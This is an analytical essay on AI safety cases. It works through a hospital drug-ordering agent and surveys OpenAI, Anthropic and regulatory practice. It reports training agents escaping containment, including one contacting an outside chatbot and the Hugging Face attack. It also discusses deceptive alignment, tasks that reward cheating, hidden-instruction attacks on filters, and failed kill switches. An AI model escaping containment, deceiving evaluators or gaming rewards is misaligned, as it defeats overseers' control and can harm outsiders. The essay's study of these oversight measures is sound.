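To meet the limit, the group has to divide it among the hazards. Equal shares would be 0.2% each, but it makes sense to give a larger share to a hazard that is expensive to reduce. A second pharmacist would cut the errors that get past approval to a fifth and lower the bound for wrong strengths to about 0.2%. The group rejected this safeguard as too expensive when it considered that hazard alone. Given the total, it has a reason to reconsider, or to collect more data, which would bring the upper bounds closer to the best estimates.

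### How doubts accumulate

The group also has to judge how confident it is in the argument as a whole. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of the four claims G3 to G6. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If no two of them can be false together, it is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. If a single mistake would make all four false, it could be as high as 95%. A group that doesn't know how the claims are related can rely only on the lowest figure, 80%.

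The 80% describes how reliable the argument for the 1% bound is, so it does not imply a 20% chance of a death. Barrett and colleagues compare this to confidence in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable those predictions are. If the safety argument is wrong, the risk could be anything. If it were then 10% a year, the overall chance of a death could be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% a year, and a medical director who saw only the 1% would badly underestimate it.

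A safety margin reduces this problem. If the agent actually drafts 6 dangerous orders a year instead of 12, the pharmacists could miss 16% of the errors that reach them, twice what G5 allows, and the risk would still be just under 1%.

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to their seven-day argument, which has seven components, including side-claims. With their illustrative probabilities, multiplying gave about 20% confidence. Adding up the doubts gave a confidence below zero, which they treated as none. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for claims about how people will behave in a future emergency. A full safety case is much larger, and with 100 components, each would need about 99.95%.

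These methods give a more thorough case a lower score, because each hidden assumption an author spells out adds a component. They also treat every claim as indispensable, though an author can sometimes support one claim in two separate ways. A second piece of evidence adds most when that evidence would be unlikely to appear if the claim were false. Suppose the group is 90% confident in a claim and runs another test that a true claim would pass 95% of the time. If a false claim would pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises the group's confidence to about 97%. If the new test resembles the earlier one so closely that a false claim would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to about 90.5%.

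Choosing a source for the starting probabilities is also hard. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate how likely each of eight objections to the cyber argument was to hold. The estimates for seven of the objections ranged from 62% to 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. That makes the method reproducible but not necessarily accurate, since a model can make the same error on every run.

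Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Even the inventors of the method that Barrett and colleagues used would rely on its results only for comparisons, such as finding the part of an argument that most needs work. In the hospital case, that part would be G6, which rests on opinion.

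### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The calculation for wrong strengths assumes that the list and the pharmacist catch errors independently. Suppose both rely on product details from the wholesaler's catalogue, and a faulty update labels a 100-milligram product as 10 milligrams. The list permits the order, the pharmacist sees the expected strength and approves it, and the 100-milligram product arrives.

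If such catalogue errors cause 5% of the six dangerous orders a year, those 0.3 orders all reach a ward. The remaining 5.7 add another 0.03 after both checks, for a total of about 0.33 a year, 11 times the group's estimate of 0.03. To stay below 0.1, catalogue errors would have to cause less than about 1.2% of the dangerous orders. A second pharmacist looking at the same screen would not help, but scanning the packages on delivery would, because the barcode comes from the manufacturer.

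Planted errors can't reveal this problem, because they are visible on the screen. The group can look for it by listing the data, software, people and money each safeguard depends on and checking for anything that appears twice. Barrett and colleagues find such overlaps in the seven-day argument, because one team with one budget might run the monitoring, revise the safety case and take the model offline. For the company that supplies the model, theft of the weights is a shared cause of failure, because it defeats all the safeguards against misuse at once.

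### Do AI safety cases begin too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following most of the practice behind it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for their safety. In AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also object that, in their cyber argument, Goemans and colleagues give evidence for their claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The seven-day argument is one way to make that connection.

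Feakins and colleagues give a worked example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. It covers two example hazards: output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides misaligned goals. The developer has to show that the controls for each hazard are sufficient during development, at deployment and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, Feakins and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, giving it written rules, checking who gets access and monitoring its output. For deceptive alignment, they suggest training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, examining its internals for signs that it detects when it is being tested, oversight by a second model, and monitoring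 after release.

The structure requires a developer to justify decisions it made long before the final tests. But the evidence consists of placeholders, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful outputs compared with earlier models. Even a real percentage would not be enough, because if filtering cut dangerous answers by 90%, a model that would have given 1,000 a week would still give 100. The case also needs a limit on the remaining risk and an argument that the controls together keep the risk within that limit. The phrase "sufficiently controlled" provides neither the limit nor the argument.

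AI developers rely heavily on tests because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training data as precisely as engineers can predict a wing's strength from its design, which they do fairly well. Evidence about design can be much stronger for the software around the model, such as the proof about the hospital's ordering program. Feakins and colleagues are right that such software is expensive to change if the assessment starts only at release. They want developers to maintain the safety case for as long as the system exists. Some researchers have also proposed separate safety cases for training runs.

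### Paperwork that confirms what its authors want

A British Nimrod military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, which the military had outsourced to industry. In the official review, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers, as Hawkins recounts. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" and listed its faults, including excessive length, obscure language and assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. The review recommended the name "risk case" instead, but the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

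MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The review did find this, but it also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care. The accident is therefore much stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general.

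The best-known critic is Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hawkins summarises three of her charges: safety case writers look for evidence that supports the conclusion they started with, write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as a document to file. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that people only write safety cases at the end, but find the first charge, confirmation bias, credible. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim.

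Neither side has strong evidence, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed at the same time. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't establish that the rules prevented accidents.

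The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to attack the case. In Hawkins' method, the author stops after each level of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, where a prosecutor corrects for the bias of the defence, and want some of the challengers to come from outside the company. They cite a missile defence system where external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Wilkinson relies on a well-paid, independent regulator to challenge the case. The hospital group could ask a pharmacist from another hospital to argue that the agent is unsafe. A good pharmacist would soon ask where the list and the screen get their data.

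Safety cases can also be too long. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they should protect will read one. Hawkins suggests marking the claims that depend on day-to-day operation so that operators can concentrate on those. A pharmacist, for example, should know that the whole case relies on somebody reading the drafts, but does not need to read the proof about the ordering program.

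### Would an AI company accept a negative answer?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases would work well at AI companies. A company under competitive pressure very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, so its researchers would feel pressure to produce a bad one. Setting out to argue that a model is safe would also make them less likely to look for signs of danger. Greenblatt proposes that companies instead publish risk reports containing the strongest evidence on both sides, past incidents, the views of employees and comments from independent reviewers.

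One objection, which Greenblatt discusses, is that this asks too little of developers, who should bear the burden of proof, especially as they can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. "The company can't show that its model is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, whereas "nobody has compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but doesn't expect a missing or poor safety case to alarm anyone into acting.

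Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That addresses the worry about researchers' attitudes better than the worry about companies, since even an excellent safety case has no effect if its readers can't or won't stop a release. Calling the document a risk report may not change much either. One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the name would make people write more openly about extreme dangers. Anthropic already publishes risk reports. The first was 104 pages long, and thezvi found some risks conspicuously missing and proposed a section listing the risks the company did not consider.

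The two formats are compatible. Greenblatt suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report and let others criticise it there, and that they should say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. The hospital group is in an easier position than an AI company because it can go back to ordering by hand. If the total stays at 5%, the medical director can refuse to sign and patients will still get their medicines.

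## Reassessing from training to release and afterwards

A medical director who signs the hospital agent's safety case approves one version of the model, with certain permissions and a certain number of pharmacists on duty. Changing any of these can invalidate the case, even if every test in it was sound, because the case applies only to what AISI calls "a particular training or deployment context". The system therefore needs a new assessment before it enters a new stage and whenever something the safety argument relies on changes.

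### Four points in a system's life

AI companies' safety policies typically schedule tests during training, before release and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Use inside the company needs its own assessment, because staff may give a model access that no customer would have. Each point brings new hazards and new evidence:

| Point | Hazards that first become possible | Evidence available by then |
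|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Poisoned data; theft of the weights; agents that break out of a practice environment | Results from earlier models; reviews of the training data; attempts to defeat the containment; tests of unfinished versions |
| Use inside the company | Leaks of confidential files; damage to the company's own code and research | Tests of the trained model; records of its behaviour in training |
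| Public release | Misuse by strangers; bad advice to customers | Red-team results; records of monitored use by staff |
| Operation | Attacks invented since release; loss of skill among users; failures shared by many customers | Incidents, complaints and records of real use |

A model can harm outsiders long before its release. For example, the Hugging Face attack began in internal tests, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

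OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its safeguards from training to release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists three reasons for strict controls at this stage: the models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and nobody reviews each of the huge number of actions in a training run.

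Once OpenAI's staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Containment is less effective at this stage, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before staff can use the model, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of earlier programming work. Good behaviour in a closed environment is weak evidence that a model will behave well with this access, since a model that couldn't read confidential files had no chance to leak them.

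Public release adds users who want the model to do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. After release, it also looks for patterns across accounts, which can reveal an attack that seems harmless in any single account.

A developer that measures a model's abilities only at the end of training may find out too late that the training itself was dangerous. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. The developer therefore has to test unfinished versions too.

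### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any such run with a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not yet produce them. At publication, the company was still writing a framework for them and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Starting the case during training would partly address the criticism that AI safety cases neglect design.

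*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The training team has to find and fix tasks that reward cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. Both requirements address problems revealed by the Hugging Face attack.

Someone who did not write the case then looks for flaws in its argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Next, the case goes to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. After a serious incident, OpenAI should look for the root cause, publish its findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. The company was reportedly already putting these recommendations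 into practice.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This protects against alerts that arrive when everyone is asleep, but an incident on 20 September, eight days before the guidelines appeared, shows its limits. An agent in training got through a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a kill switch had failed.

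A pause triggered by unanswered alerts would probably not have helped, because someone had answered this alert. According to OpenAI's November account, work now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which closes part of the gap. A central control can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Detecting a problem and deciding to stop will usually take longer than that.

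### Do the vetoes and dissent reports work?

Giving several reviewers a veto helps only if they think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a dangerous flaw half the time. If they work independently, at least one spots it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same summary from the training team, the figure could be as low as 50%. Vetoes can also stop sound training runs. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject one sound run in twenty, about 14% of sound runs would be vetoed.

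The guidelines would also make senior leaders' performance reviews depend on the safety case and on how they respond to incidents, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) notes. That gives leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to classify an incident as minor. OpenAI's disclosure policy partly corrects for this by letting any employee nominate an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

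All these procedures depend on people being willing to object. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their abrupt dismissal from OpenAI in autumn 2026 has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, much of it about contacts with outside organisations, and they don't claim that the company fired anyone for writing a dissent report. But a potential dissenter who is unsure why they were dismissed may well write a mild report.

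A company can test its procedure much as the hospital group tests its pharmacists, by planting a serious flaw in a practice safety case and seeing whether the dissenter finds it and a reviewer vetoes the run. The dissenter should report to a manager outside the training team.

### What reopens a case

The people who sign a safety case should write down at the time what would make it invalid. OpenAI's governance framework promises to record foreseeable conditions under which the justification for a model "may no longer hold". For the hospital agent and its model, the list might include:

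- a new capability, such as a version of the model that breaks into 6 practice networks instead of 2;
- a new tool, such as permission to send emails;
- a new user group, such as a children's ward, where the right dose depends on body weight;
- a new attack, such as a hidden instruction that gets past the present filter;
- an incident, including one at another hospital that uses the same agent;
- a failed assumption, such as the discovery that the list of permitted strengths and the pharmacist's screen share a faulty catalogue.

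A new capability can appear without retraining, so OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Failed assumptions are easy to miss because the system may not have changed. Any argument that relied on OpenAI's kill switch was already wrong before 20 September, but nobody had reason to re-examine it until the switch failed. The September guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate their safety case.

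One model's failure can also invalidate the safety case for another, because developers use models to write training data and grade answers for later models. If an earlier model turns out to be misaligned, the developer has to know where its output was used. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants every such use to be traceable, so that staff can undo the effects.

### Warning measures chosen in advance

A warning measure is a number the team monitors, with a level at which it has agreed to act. Setting the level in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a release is close.

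The warning has to come early enough for the company to build safeguards before the model reaches the threshold. The company in the example planned to start preparing safeguards when its model could break into 3 of 10 practice networks, and set its threshold at 5. Suppose the next model gains one network every four weeks during training, the company tests it every four weeks, and the safeguards take eight weeks to build (all figures are invented). The model might reach 3 just after a test. The company would learn this at the next test, almost four weeks later, with little more than four weeks left before the model reached 5. The company therefore has to start preparing at 2, or test more often.

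The measure should also count something common enough to show a change quickly. The agent produces about six dangerous drafts a year. If the hospital group investigated whenever there were three or more in a month, it would catch a tripling of the rate in the first month only about 19% of the time. The agent produces about six wrong-strength drafts a month in total. Investigating whenever there were 13 or more of these in a month would catch a tripling in the first month more than 90% of the time, with a false alarm in only about one month in a hundred.

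This assumes that harmless and dangerous errors increase together. The count also depends on somebody noticing the errors, so it would fall if pharmacists stopped reading the drafts. The group needs the test with planted errors as a second measure.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers across companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would help to show when a model had reached a threshold. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold. Perplexity could give an early general warning, but separate tests would still be needed to show which dangerous tasks the model can do.

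### Letting the agent order by itself

Suppose the hospital group wants to save time by letting the agent send all orders without a pharmacist's approval. The team goes through the safety case and marks each claim:

| Claim | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G1. The agent is acceptably safe | Falls | It depends on G2, and the case covers only orders that a pharmacist approves |
| G2. At most a 1% chance a year of a death from a wrong strength | Falls | The upper bound rises to 12% |
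| G3. At most 12 dangerous drafts a year | Stands for now | The agent is the same, but pharmacists will no longer find and record its errors |
| G4. The list lets at most one in ten through | Stands | The list is the same |
| G5. Pharmacists miss at most 8% | Falls | Pharmacists no longer check |
| G6. At most one in ten dangerous orders that reach a ward kills | Stands | It still rests on doctors' opinion |
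| Misuse: the agent doesn't make theft easier | Reopened | No pharmacist sees a suspiciously large order |
| Security: a hijacked agent can't send an order by itself | Falls | The new program doesn't require approval |
| Misalignment: the agent doesn't try to get dangerous drafts approved | Needs rewriting | It no longer needs anyone's approval to do harm |
| Staff: pharmacists keep the skill to spot errors | Reopened | They get less practice |

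The 12% comes from multiplying the remaining upper limits (12 × 0.1 × 0.1). Even with the group's best estimates, the chance of a death is about 6% a year, so the medical director should refuse.

A smaller change might pass, such as letting the agent send up to 300 orders a day for vitamins, bandages and similar goods while a separate program checks every product against a short list and limits the quantities. The evidence for G3, G4 and G6 would still apply. The five pharmacists would have 340 drafts each instead of 400, or about 85 seconds per draft instead of 72. They would probably miss fewer errors, but the group would have to measure G5 again.

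To support the security claim, the team would now have to prove that the agent can send only listed products without approval. Protecting the list would also become more important, because an intruder who added morphine to it could bypass the pharmacists. The team would have to redo part of the case, which is much less work than starting again.

### Delay and lighter updates

Reassessment takes time and computing power. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks, and after the September incident it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about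 20% computing overhead.

OpenAI says that pausing also put it at a competitive disadvantage, which shared thresholds are meant to reduce. Competitive pressure can also affect safety assessments. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

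How much a delay matters depends on what the update does. The group estimates that 0.03 dangerous orders a year reach a ward. If a new version of the hospital agent would halve that number, waiting six weeks for a full assessment would let only about 0.002 more dangerous orders through. But if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using, the group should install it after a short check and finish the assessment afterwards.

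Lighter checks are also unavoidable when updates come faster than full assessments can be completed. A hospital group that receives a new version every month can't spend six weeks assessing each one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines lighter tests at chosen trigger points with a full assessment before a model goes on the market, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains.

Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The exception for an upcoming model is reasonable only if that model is released on time and people stop using the old one. Otherwise, an outdated report could continue to cover a model in wide use.

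Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update makes dangerous drafts 6% more common, no single update looks important, but after a year the rate has doubled from 6 to 12, the most that G3 allows. The group should therefore compare each version with the version it last fully assessed, rather than with the previous month's.

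## What published assessments cover and who checks them

The hospital group can test its agent on its own wards, but like nearly everyone else who uses a commercial AI model, it depends on the developer's published documents for most of what it knows about the underlying model. Developers usually publish a framework, which sets out the dangers they will assess and how they will respond, and a system card with test results for each model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

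### Three companies compared

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 since 8 July 2026) cover only severe or catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, has a similar limit, and it describes methods rather than results for a particular model. The table also includes Anthropic's August risk report and its separate report on society.

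| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025 plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes. Ability tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | Yes. Tests for chemical and biological weapons; attacks on its filters by bug hunters and an automated red team | Yes. Tests against capability thresholds; red teams attack the safeguards |
| Reliability | No separate category | No separate category | Left out, apart from a list of precautions |
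| Security | Yes. Outside certification, audits and penetration tests | Yes. Published goals and progress reports | Yes, as a safeguard against misuse |
| Misalignment | Partly. Tiers for loss of control, most of them provisional | Yes. A structured argument from tests, training history and monitoring | Yes. Planned training methods and monitoring |
| Systemic effects | Only manipulation of public opinion, with no tiers yet | A separate self-assessment | Left out |
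| Who decides | The company, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The company; METR reviewed two sections of the August risk report | The company |

Published assessments cover misuse most thoroughly. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for getting past its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated red team with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This comparison is more informative than a refusal rate alone, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself.

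A company's own report can also contain bad news. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also downgraded its verdict from February, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic divides the argument behind its "low" rating for misalignment risk into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Its report includes a review by Claude, which can reveal gaps in the argument, but a model's approval is weak evidence when its own trustworthiness is in question. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second when it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and may change them substantially.

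### Reasons for the gaps

OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns before an election. OpenAI explains that the field is young and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The point about monitoring is sensible, but OpenAI could still set a limit for what its monitors find, such as how many people a campaign may reach before the company has to restrict access. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information.

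Published assessments mostly leave out ordinary mistakes because of how companies define severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a model's bad advice about medicines killed 60 people in a year, one at a time, no single incident would come near that threshold.

Google DeepMind leaves mistakes to ordinary engineering and structural risks mainly to others. Anthropic covers effects on society in a separate document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses progress towards goals such as stronger democracy and widely shared benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that it can reach some of these goals only with partners. The report's foreword gives many examples of good results, such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak. Such examples can't show how often harm occurs, so they can't replace measurements of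 effects such as lost skills.

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, though it publishes marked-up comparisons that show the changes. The August risk report used new thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

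Some developers publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only 9 had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders can't use those results.

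### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks of the most capable models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's framework uses the same four categories.

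A biological attack by one person therefore counts legally as a systemic risk, although it is a case of misuse and not a systemic effect. Signatories also have to consider other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, but the code leaves them more room to decide which ones matter. They set their own level of acceptable risk. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

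California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the law's reasoning that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later.

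The checks on published assessments are weaker than their coverage. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step but want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California must also still decide how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports to handle first. Its decisions will matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

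AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply.

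None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable risk. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks, and another is that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. AISI tests many models, but it isn't a regulator. It can't require access to a model before release or make a company act when the two disagree about the danger.

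The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. But ministers would be working with the same unreliable figures as the companies, and British law would have limited reach because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

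California also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

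These are allegations, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But people who can't see the full list have no way to tell.

California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. More importantly, the state also seeks court orders to change how the company works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If California wins, companies will have more reason to make sure their safety statements are true, but they may also write vaguer ones unless the law specifies what the statements must contain.

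### What access an auditor needs

Companies still largely decide for themselves when outsiders check their work. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek such input. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's then-current policy 90% for sharing test results but 50% for having outsiders repeat the tests, because the policy didn't require them to be repeated.

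An auditor needs access to whatever the safety argument depends on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that, in early 2025, outside evaluators mostly saw models only after developers had added safeguards. If such a model gives no help with a weapon, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is only refusing. Some evaluators now get more access, such as AISI, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

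METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

For the section on automated AI research, METR also received extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any conclusion depended on the missing text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One disagreement doesn't prove that better access leads to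 tougher reviews, but under the second set of terms readers know when something important is missing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact already gives up too much. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons.

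Some redaction is unavoidable, because an unredacted audit of bioweapon safeguards could teach people how to get around them. METR's right to disclose redactions is a reasonable compromise, and someone independent of both sides could settle disputes.

Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are as useless as none. This is true of unsorted files, but an auditor can learn a lot from a few well-chosen records. Suppose a company has published 27 of its 80 incidents, and an auditor draws five at random from the complete list. The chance that all five have been published is about 0.3%, so the auditor would almost certainly discover that the public list is incomplete. Staff would still have to confirm that the internal list is complete.

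### Who pays the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as companies choose their financial auditors. A known weakness of this arrangement is that a client can replace an auditor it finds too strict.

An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on the company for permission to test the next model. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's recent evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. METR could evaluate DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, because anyone can download them.

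Auditors who work inside a company can also lose their independence. Chiodo warns that those who have a desk there and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Career moves weaken the separation between assessors and developers too. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves. They don't discredit it, but they suggest that few experts have no tie to a developer.

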